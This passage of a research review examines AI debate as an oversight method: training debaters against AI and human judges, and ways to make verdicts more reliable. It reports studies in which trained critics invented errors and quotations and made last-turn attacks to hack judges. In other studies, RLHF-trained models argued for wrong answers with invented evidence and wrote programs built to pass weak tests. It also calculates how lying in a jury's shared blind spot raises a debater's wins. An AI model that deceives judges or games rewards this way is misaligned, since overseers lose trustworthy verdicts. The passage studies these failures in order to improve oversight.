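It is less clear whether the critic has to be trained as well. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) used selection to study this question on programming problems, visual puzzles and formal proofs in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*. On the programming problems, choosing the solutions that an AI judge rated highest lowered accuracy. Adding a critic prevented this drop, and selecting the most damaging critiques as well made no detectable difference. In preliminary tests by Kenton and colleagues, however, an untrained critic was no better than no critic.

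Gould and colleagues used only 28 questions in their main experiments and say they could have missed small gains. The results may also disagree because the solvers were optimized against the critic to different degrees. A fixed critic may be good enough when the solver gets a few dozen attempts at each problem, but a solver in training has many thousands of chances to learn what that critic misses.

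### Better answers and dishonest critics

The critics in these experiments did not become more truthful. Kenton and colleagues instructed most of their critics to be honest and to confirm correct solutions. Early in training the critics often confirmed them, but by the end they rarely did, because they received more reward for persuading the judge that the solution was wrong. Some of their objections pointed to steps the solver had skipped, and others were quibbles about the wording of the problem. When the researchers weakened the judge by making it answer briefly and without reasoning first, the critics also invented errors and quotations.

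Kenton and colleagues needed a strict word limit to make debate work. Without one, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won on almost every problem. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a blog post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, add that the solver's accuracy then collapsed. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this, but it also left the critic less room to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues conclude that debate training probably teaches debaters to hack the judge unless developers restrict them.

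Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, saw much the same with smaller models. Their solver became more accurate at competition mathematics, and with a weak judge it did better than a solver trained without a critic. Meanwhile, the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. In longer debates it first agreed with the solution, then attacked it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct answers. A stronger judge slowed this but didn't stop it.

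Wells and colleagues had only one run of each kind on one set of problems, and had put more work into the instructions for debate than into those for the comparison. They attribute the critic's behaviour to the rules of their game, under which the critic always gained by attacking and always had the last word. Both rules are easy to change, but they don't know whether that would solve the problem or only lead the critic to a subtler trick.

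Answers improved while verdicts got worse because training depends on the difference between the rewards for right and wrong answers. Suppose 70% of solutions are right, and a judge at first accepts 90% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. The judge's accuracy is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 81%. After the critic learns to pressure the judge into rejecting solutions, the judge accepts only 20% of the right ones and 5% of the wrong ones. Its accuracy falls to 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.95 = 42.5%, worse than a coin toss. But the judge is four times as likely to accept a right solution as a wrong one, so the solver still learns to produce right ones.

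Brown-Cohen and Kenton are willing to accept some dishonesty from the critic because, after training, the developer keeps only the solver's first answer and discards the rest of the debate. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer, who argues the client's case whether or not the client is guilty. Accepting this dishonesty is reasonable if the developer wants only a well-trained solver, but it doesn't help someone who wants to use the verdicts, for example to decide whether a particular safety claim is true.

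It also assumes that false objections hurt right answers less than sound objections hurt wrong ones. In mathematics, the judge can check an objection by rereading the step it attacks. In the dispute over the deleted test, a critic could invent a history of the agent hiding earlier faults, and a judge who can't see the records would have no more reason to doubt it than a true report. If invented objections work equally well against right and wrong answers, both earn the same reward and the solver learns nothing about the truth.

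Another experiment by Kenton and colleagues suggests that it isn't always easy to convince a judge of the truth. During training, they rewarded the critic whenever the judge's verdict matched the answer key, but the critic improved only slowly. The same model could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones when they rewarded it for that directly, so it had the ability but struggled to convince the judge. The researchers suspect that the judge was too inconsistent to learn from or too hard to persuade.

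### When people judge a trained model

All of the training so far used AI judges. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how RLHF, the ordinary method of training on human feedback, affects people's verdicts, though without an opposing debater. The researchers trained one model to answer questions about stories and defend its answers, and another to write short programs. They paid 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering to judge the answers, and 10 students who could program to judge the programs. The readers had the story in front of them for three minutes, and the programmers had ten minutes to inspect and run each program.

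| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval of all answers | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, a model of human verdicts on such questions | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, a model of general user preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests like those people write | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

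Training hardly made the answers more correct. On questions about stories, the trained model argued more consistently for wrong answers and supported them with more convincing evidence, some of it invented. Its programs were harder to read but more likely to pass the few tests that people tried. Evaluators spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones and still made more mistakes, so laziness doesn't explain the errors.

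Wen and colleagues never asked the models to mislead anyone. When they used actual correctness as the reward, the model's wrong answers misled people far less often, so the cause was probably the flawed reward and not training in general. The flawed rewards came from automatic substitutes for human judgment, but what the models learned from them also worked on people, so a developer can't assume that tricks learned from an AI judge will fail on a human one.

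This is strong evidence that training against human-like judgments can make a model more convincing without making it more truthful, but the model was trained without an opponent. An opposing debater could have pointed out that a quotation wasn't in the story, or suggested an input that made the program fail. The evaluators also had little time. The study doesn't show how many of the wrong answers evaluators would still have accepted after a debate.

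A model trained without an opponent can fool AI judges just as badly. In one experiment on school mathematics, a model learned from its own judgments of its answers. The share of answers it approved rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at 20%. A panel of three judges still accepted 55% of the errors, so the judging mistakes were largely systematic and a vote wouldn't remove them. Asking the judge to solve the problem before using the proposed answer cut its wrong approvals from 71.9% to 1.2%. This only works when the judge can solve the problem, but developers want to use debate on problems that are too hard for the judge.

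In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models with AI judges in 12 combinations. Training never raised accuracy on new math problems by more than 4 percentage points, although the judges came to accept more answers in every combination where Wang recorded this. Rewarding the larger model for correct answers, rather than for the judge's approval, raised its accuracy by 5.4 points, so it could have learned more from a better reward. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start were fooled less, but by the end even the best judge accepted about half of the wrong answers, and the others accepted between 76% and 99%.

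### Human judges and claims they cannot check

The studies differ in who judged, whether the models were trained, and how much the judge could check:

| Study | Judge | Training or selection | What the judge could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | AI, with a smaller human test | Selection | Quotes from a hidden story |
| Radhakrishnan | AI | Training | Quotes from a hidden story |
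| Arnesen and colleagues | AI trained on human verdicts | Training | Quotes from a hidden story |
| Kenton and colleagues | AI | Training | Steps in a mathematical solution |
| Wells and colleagues | AI | Training | Steps in a mathematical solution |
| Gould and colleagues | AI | Selection | Programs, puzzles and proofs |
| Wen and colleagues | Human, after training on automatic rewards | Training without an opponent | A story or program, for a few minutes |
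| Wang | AI | Training without an opponent | Steps in a mathematical solution |

In all eight, the researchers knew the right answers. Guan and Hou's *When Debate Fails* also trained models, using a version of prover-estimator debate, but its tasks had verifiable answers too.

No study has trained debaters against human judges on claims that the judges couldn't check. None of these researchers used live human verdicts as the reward, and an obvious reason is the time that judging would take. Wells and colleagues held 512 debates in each step of training, or 51,200 in a run of 100 steps. At ten minutes per debate, one small run would need about 8,500 hours of human judging. A model that predicts human verdicts could do most of this judging, as Irving and colleagues proposed, but the debaters might then learn to exploit the predictor's mistakes as well as people's.

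Whether the hopeful results would carry over depends on what the correct side can offer that the wrong side can't. In the hidden-story experiments it had better quotes, and in mathematics it had steps that hold up on rereading, and competition rewarded debaters for finding these. If the judge can't check anything, invented evidence may work just as well, as false claims did in the political persuasion experiments.

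Kenton and colleagues likewise expect persuasive but unsound arguments to be much harder to recognize on subjective questions than in mathematics. To test this without paying for thousands of human verdicts during training, researchers could train debaters against a model of human judges on obscure facts, withhold the sources, and then have people judge debates from before and after training. If people judged the later debates less accurately, the debaters would have learned to be convincing rather than truthful.

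## What makes human verdicts more reliable?

Debaters gain less from learning to cause mistakes if judges make fewer of them. A developer could choose judges more carefully, discard doubtful verdicts, use a jury of several people, change the rules of the debate or use an AI judge. Most of these remedies have raised accuracy in at least one experiment, but they mainly remove mistakes that differ from judge to judge. Mistakes that most judges share often remain, and a jury can make them more common.

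### Choosing judges without an answer key

Khan and colleagues started with 30 people whom a recruitment platform had vetted for general reasoning skill. Each judged 24 practice questions and saw the right answers afterwards, then judged another 24 without seeing the answers. The researchers dropped everyone in the bottom quarter for agreement with the other judges, and everyone whose written explanations they rated as poor. They ignored accuracy because a developer wouldn't know the answers to the questions that matter. When they checked afterwards, ranking the judges by agreement gave much the same order as ranking them by accuracy.

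Agreement with the majority is a good substitute for accuracy only when the majority is usually right. If the majority is right on 80 of 100 questions, a judge who always sides with it has perfect agreement but is right only 80 times, while a judge who is right every time agrees with it on only 80 questions and might be dropped. This risk was small in Khan and colleagues' study, where most verdicts were right. But on a subject where most people share a misconception, filtering judges by agreement would tend to remove the people who don't share it, and on questions of value it would remove people with minority views.

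The effect of the selection is hard to measure because the nine people who left took no part in the main experiment. If they had been right in 78% of debates, keeping them would have lowered the average from 88% to 85%. Judges differed less in debates than in consultancies, where some were much easier to fool, so careful selection probably matters less in debate.

The judges earned $35 an hour and spent over a thousand hours on 6,476 verdicts, or at least $5.40 per verdict. At that price, having humans judge the 51,200 debates in Wells and colleagues' training run would cost more than $270,000.

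### Perfect records and luck

The two best judges in Michael and colleagues' study judged 36 human debates between them and were right every time. The better half of the judges were right at least 90% of the time. The top two might be the "superjudges" that Irving and Askell hoped for, but with so few debates, some people will have perfect records by luck.

If all 19 participants had the same 84% chance of judging a debate correctly and split the 154 debates equally, each would judge about eight and have a 25% chance of making no mistakes. We should then expect four or five perfect records by luck. The two participants who did have perfect records judged more than eight debates each. If they judged 18 each, an average judge would have only a 4% chance of matching either record, so luck alone is a less likely explanation.

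Even if the pair were better than average, 36 right verdicts don't show that they never err, because judges who are wrong 8% of the time would still get 36 in a row right about 5% of the time. Since Michael and colleagues picked out the pair after seeing the results, the pair's true error rate is probably higher than their record suggests. A developer should choose judges by their accuracy on one set of questions and then measure their accuracy on another.

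Training is an alternative to selection, although a course on fallacies may only make people more suspicious of every argument.

### Discarding unsure verdicts

If confident verdicts are right more often, a developer can keep those and discard the rest. Khan and colleagues tested this with a threshold of 75% confidence, and Carro and colleagues with several thresholds, the strictest of which was 85%. The accuracy of the discarded verdicts follows from the other figures:

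| | Verdicts kept | Accuracy of all verdicts | Accuracy of those kept | Accuracy of those discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 65% | 88% | 94% | about 77% |
| Carro and colleagues | 27.6% | 61.3% | 75.0% | about 56% |

With verified quotes, the threshold removed about two thirds of the mistakes and a third of the verdicts. On unfamiliar science, it removed nearly three quarters of the verdicts, and a quarter of the remaining ones were still wrong. To keep 100 verdicts, a developer would need about 154 debates with verified quotes or 362 on unfamiliar science.

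A confidence threshold helped even less in Michael and colleagues' study, where judges who were at least 95% sure were right 88% of the time, compared with 84% overall. Rahman and colleagues also found that judges were most overconfident when they were more than 80% sure, and a threshold would keep those verdicts.

Khan and colleagues may have had better results because they taught their judges to report confidence. At first they showed judges a score that rewarded good calibration, but many judges thought they could maximize it by always being as confident as possible. The researchers removed the score, had every judge complete a calibration exercise of one to two hours, and capped confidence at 95%. In the main experiment, their judges were underconfident in debates.

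Discarding verdicts that fall below a threshold tends to leave the easy questions, so training may have little effect on the hard ones, which are the reason for using debate. It also gives a debater who expects to lose a reason to confuse the judge, since a discarded verdict is better for them than a defeat. And a threshold can't remove mistakes caused by misconceptions that people feel sure about.

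### Asking several judges

If *n* judges each have a probability *p* of being right and err independently, the probability that their majority is right is

Σ C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2,

where *n* is odd and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* judges out of *n*. For five judges, this is

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

With *p* = 0.60, the three terms are 0.346, 0.259 and 0.078, which add up to 0.68. With *p* = 0.45, the total is 0.41. This is the Condorcet jury theorem, under which a majority is more accurate than a single judge when *p* is above one half and less accurate when it is below:

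| One judge | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 43% | 41% |
| 60% | 65% | 68% |
| 75% | 84% | 90% |

Five judges cost five times as much as one, and they add only eight points when each is right 60% of the time.

Carro and colleagues tested voting without recruiting anyone new, by putting together 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate. They counted simple majorities, then weighted each vote by the judge's confidence:

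| | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Individual judges | 48.5% | 58.6% |
| Majority of three | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Majority of three, weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The rise from 45.8% to 65.3% is the largest improvement that Carro and colleagues report for human judges, but most of it comes from reading the debate. Within the last column, voting adds about four points with a simple majority and nearly seven with weighting. Weighting raised the number of groups that were right only from 45 to 47, so it may not have helped at all. With 72 groups, the true figure for weighted voting could be anywhere from about 54% to 76%. The simple majority's 62.5% is almost exactly what the formula predicts for three independent judges with 58.6% accuracy.

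Pooling worked better for Khan and colleagues, who had between four and eight verdicts on each question. Combining up to six votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy in debates from 88% to between 95% and 98%. However, each judge had read a separately generated debate. If an honest debater chose weak quotes in one debate, a different debate might have had better ones, so pooling also averaged out the debaters' mistakes. The researchers don't know whether more of the gain came from averaging out the judges' mistakes or the debaters'. A developer who wants the same result may need several debates as well as several judges.

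When Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo judge the same debates repeatedly, a majority of three votes was about four percentage points more accurate than a single vote, but adding more votes didn't help further. In consultancies, voting made GPT-4-Turbo slightly less accurate. A model that judges the same case repeatedly makes most of the same mistakes each time.

### When a jury makes shared mistakes worse

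People also share mistakes, and the groups Carro and colleagues formed show how voting affects those mistakes. Most members held a true general belief about the topic in half the groups and a false one in the other half.

| Accuracy after the debate | True general belief | False general belief |
|---|---|---|
| Individual judges | 70% | 44% |
| Majority of three, grouped by most members' belief | 83% | 42% |

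Voting made the well-informed groups much more accurate but did not improve the accuracy of the others. Each group figure is based on only 36 groups, but the pattern matches the formula's prediction.

A jury can therefore raise average accuracy while giving debaters more reason to lie. Consider again the judge who is right 90% of the time on nine tenths of questions and 30% of the time on the rest. Replacing this judge with a jury of five similar but independent judges changes the figures as follows:

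| | One judge | Jury of five |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on most questions | 90% | 99% |
| Accuracy in the blind spot | 30% | 16% |
| Overall accuracy | 84% | 91% |
| Wins for a debater who lies only in the blind spot | 88% | 98% |

A debater who is always honest wins as often as the judges are right. Compared with that, telling lies in the judges' blind spot raises the debater's win rate by four points with one judge and nearly seven with the jury. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would wrongly think the jury had made training safer.

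Recruiting jurors with different backgrounds can help if some of them don't share the mistake. Suppose three of the five jurors have a 70% chance of being right on a blind-spot question and the other two still have 30%. Their majority is now right about 58% of the time, slightly better than chance. But the developer has to guess in advance which backgrounds matter. Five software engineers might all misjudge why an agent would delete a failing test, and adding engineers from other companies may not help if the whole profession makes the same assumption.

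### Letting judges discuss the question

Carro and colleagues also had 127 people discuss the question in small groups after reading a debate. A researcher ran each session with neutral prompts and ended it after three to ten minutes. Accuracy fell from 63.0% before the discussion to 62.2% after it. Only 13 people changed their answer, seven of them to the wrong one. Average confidence still rose from 66% to 71%, so a developer who took confidence as a sign of accuracy would have been misled.

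Discussion has made people more accurate on other tasks. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds* (2018), Navajas, Niella and colleagues asked thousands of people at a live event to estimate quantities such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, then to agree on estimates in groups of five. The average of just four groups' agreed estimates was more accurate than the average of everyone's original estimates. In *Arguments, more than confidence, explain the good performance of reasoning groups* (2014), Trouche, Sander and Mercier gave people reasoning puzzles. The group member with the right answer nearly always convinced the others, even when someone else was more confident.

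Discussion can help people solve a puzzle, because the solution is easy to confirm once someone explains it, or estimate a height, because they can pool different facts and discard absurd guesses. But Carro and colleagues' judges knew little about the subject beyond what was in the debate, and nobody could demonstrate which debater was right. Discussion should help judges more when one of them has noticed something the others missed, such as a contradiction between two of Alice's statements.

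Groups can also pressure members who disagree. Carro and colleagues gave AI judges true or false general beliefs and had them deliberate in panels of three, all copies of Claude Sonnet 4. Judges in the minority changed their answer 25% of the time, compared with 8% for those in the majority. When the panel had to agree, minority judges changed their answer 54% of the time and majority judges 5%, and accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. Some of that fall came from the scoring, since the 4% of panels that never agreed counted as wrong.

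Panels of seven judges drawn at random from five AI models improved from 58% to 64% through deliberation, while panels of seven copies of one model fell from 51% to 48%. The judges in the mixed panels also had different demographic descriptions in their instructions, so it isn't clear which kind of diversity mattered. For human juries, an easy precaution is to record every vote before anyone speaks, so that the developer can still use the independent verdicts if discussion makes the jury less accurate.

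### Cross-examination

Besides using a jury, a developer can change the rules of the debate. One option is cross-examination, in which a debater questions a saved copy of its opponent. Barnes and Christiano used this against ambiguous terms.

Suppose Alice says that the agent "knew about" the duplicate test before it deleted the failing one. If Bob shows that the agent never compared the two tests, Alice can say she meant only that it had opened the file. If he asks why opening the file matters, she can go back to implying that the agent recognized the duplicate. Cross-examination lets Bob ask a copy of Alice, saved when she made the claim, which meaning she intended. The copy can't tell which meaning will be convenient later, so it has to commit to one, and Bob can quote its answer to the judge.

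With language models, a developer can make such a copy by reloading the debate as it stood when Alice made the statement.

Cross-examination might even help with claims the judge can't check. If Alice says that deleted tests had caught a real fault 83.4% of the time, Bob could separately ask two copies of Alice how many cases this figure is based on. If one says 500 and the other says 1,000, the judge can tell without seeing any records that at least one answer is false. But matching answers prove little, because training may teach a debater to invent the same details every time. Cross-examination also doesn't solve obfuscated arguments, since a debater can answer consistently about an argument whose flaw nobody can find.

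None of the recent experiments with human judges measured how much cross-examination improves verdicts. Khan and colleagues let judges question the debaters, which made no difference, but those debaters knew everything that had been said so far. Cross-examination also gives the judge more to read.

Another possible rule is that a debater caught lying loses. Michael and colleagues decided against it because honest debaters make mistakes too. Their judges usually voted against anyone caught in an obvious lie anyway, which sometimes led to the wrong verdict. In 8% of the wrong verdicts on human debates, the honest side had said something false and been exposed. At least one of these debaters had lied deliberately, thinking it would help. The rule should work better with debaters who rarely make mistakes, as long as the judge can tell who lied.

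### AI judges compared with people

AI judges cost much less than people, and several studies have had both judge the same kind of debate. These are their accuracies after debate:

| Study | AI judge | People | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 88% | 76% |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | 70.1% | 69.8% |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o with human personas | 70.1% | 77.3% to 78.5% |
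| Carro and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.6% | 79.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 57.6% | 90.4% |
| Carro and colleagues | Gemma-3-4B, a small model | 57.6% | 47.5% |

The table doesn't show that AI models have become better judges of arguments than people. In Khan and colleagues' study, people did better than models when neither could see the story and both had to rely on the debate. In Carro and colleagues' study, the larger models mostly knew the answers already. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 85% of the time before reading any debate, and reading one lowered its accuracy by six points. GPT-5.2 rose from 85% to 90%. People started at 41% and gained 16 points, so they learned more from the debates but still ended up less accurate. GPT-4-Turbo dates from 2023, so current models may well judge hidden-text debates better than people do.

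AI judges have weaknesses that people mostly lack. Khan and colleagues found that AI judges favour longer arguments, are overconfident, and can reach a different verdict depending on which answer comes first. The order of the answers affected people much less, at least when they read a debate. Carro and colleagues found that order had a very large effect on small models. Gemma-3-4B was right 68% of the time when the true side's argument came first and 27% when it came second. A developer can detect this bias by having the model judge each debate twice with the sides swapped, but that doesn't reveal which of two conflicting verdicts is right.

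Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o descriptions of their human participants, including each person's politics and beliefs about COVID-19. With these personas, GPT-4o was more accurate than both the people described and GPT-4o without a persona. Also giving the debaters the persona made little difference.

Carro and colleagues got very different results when they told models to hold a false belief. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 13% of the time before debate and 8% after, while people who really held a false belief improved from 20% to 44%. People may be more open to correction than the model was. But the researchers had told the model both to answer from its assigned perspective and to revise it for sufficiently strong reasons. The model may have given more weight to the first instruction, in which case the result is weak evidence of how a model responds when its own belief is wrong.

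People and AI models can also check each other. GPT-4o without a persona agreed with Rahman and colleagues' human judges on 67.9% of debate verdicts. If each was right about 70% of the time on those debates, both would have been right on about 54% and both wrong on about 14%, so the verdicts they agreed on would have been right about 79% of the time. That is better than either alone, but 14% is more than the 9% we would expect if their mistakes were independent. Keeping only the agreed verdicts would also discard about a third of the debates.

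Having people talk with AI models has helped less. In Carro and colleagues' study, 105 people each discussed a debate with two AI models that argued for opposite answers. The people's accuracy rose from 54% to 57%, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

### When debate helps a weak AI judge

An AI judge can replace people only if debate makes it more accurate than it is alone. Before their main study, Khan and colleagues had GPT-4 judge debates between copies of itself on ten standard tests, with the same information as the debaters. On nine of the tests, it was less accurate than when it answered directly. Claude 2, a weaker model, was no more accurate on general-knowledge questions when it judged debates between copies of GPT-4. Debate helped when the judge couldn't see the text that the questions were about.

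Carro and colleagues report that later studies found similar results. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) found that debate has little advantage over direct answers when the judge has the same information as the debaters. Debate can even reduce accuracy if the judge is the same model as the debaters or a much weaker one. *Debate helps weak judges reward stronger models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

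Elasky and colleagues' condition makes sense, because debaters who know no more than the judge can only add persuasion. But it may not be enough, since the judge must also be able to follow the debaters' arguments. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the gap between judge and debaters is neither too small nor too large. In their study, debate hurt Claude Sonnet 4, which may have been too close to the debaters in ability, and Gemma-3-4B, which may have been too weak to evaluate their arguments.

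Their human judges don't quite fit this pattern, because debate helped them even though the researchers presume they had the largest gap. These judges may have known much less than the debaters about exascale computing but still been able to follow a short argument about it. A judge can learn missing facts from a debate, but weaker reasoning can prevent that. None of these comparisons varied the gaps in knowledge and reasoning separately, so they can't show how far a judge's reasoning can fall behind the debaters' before debate stops helping.
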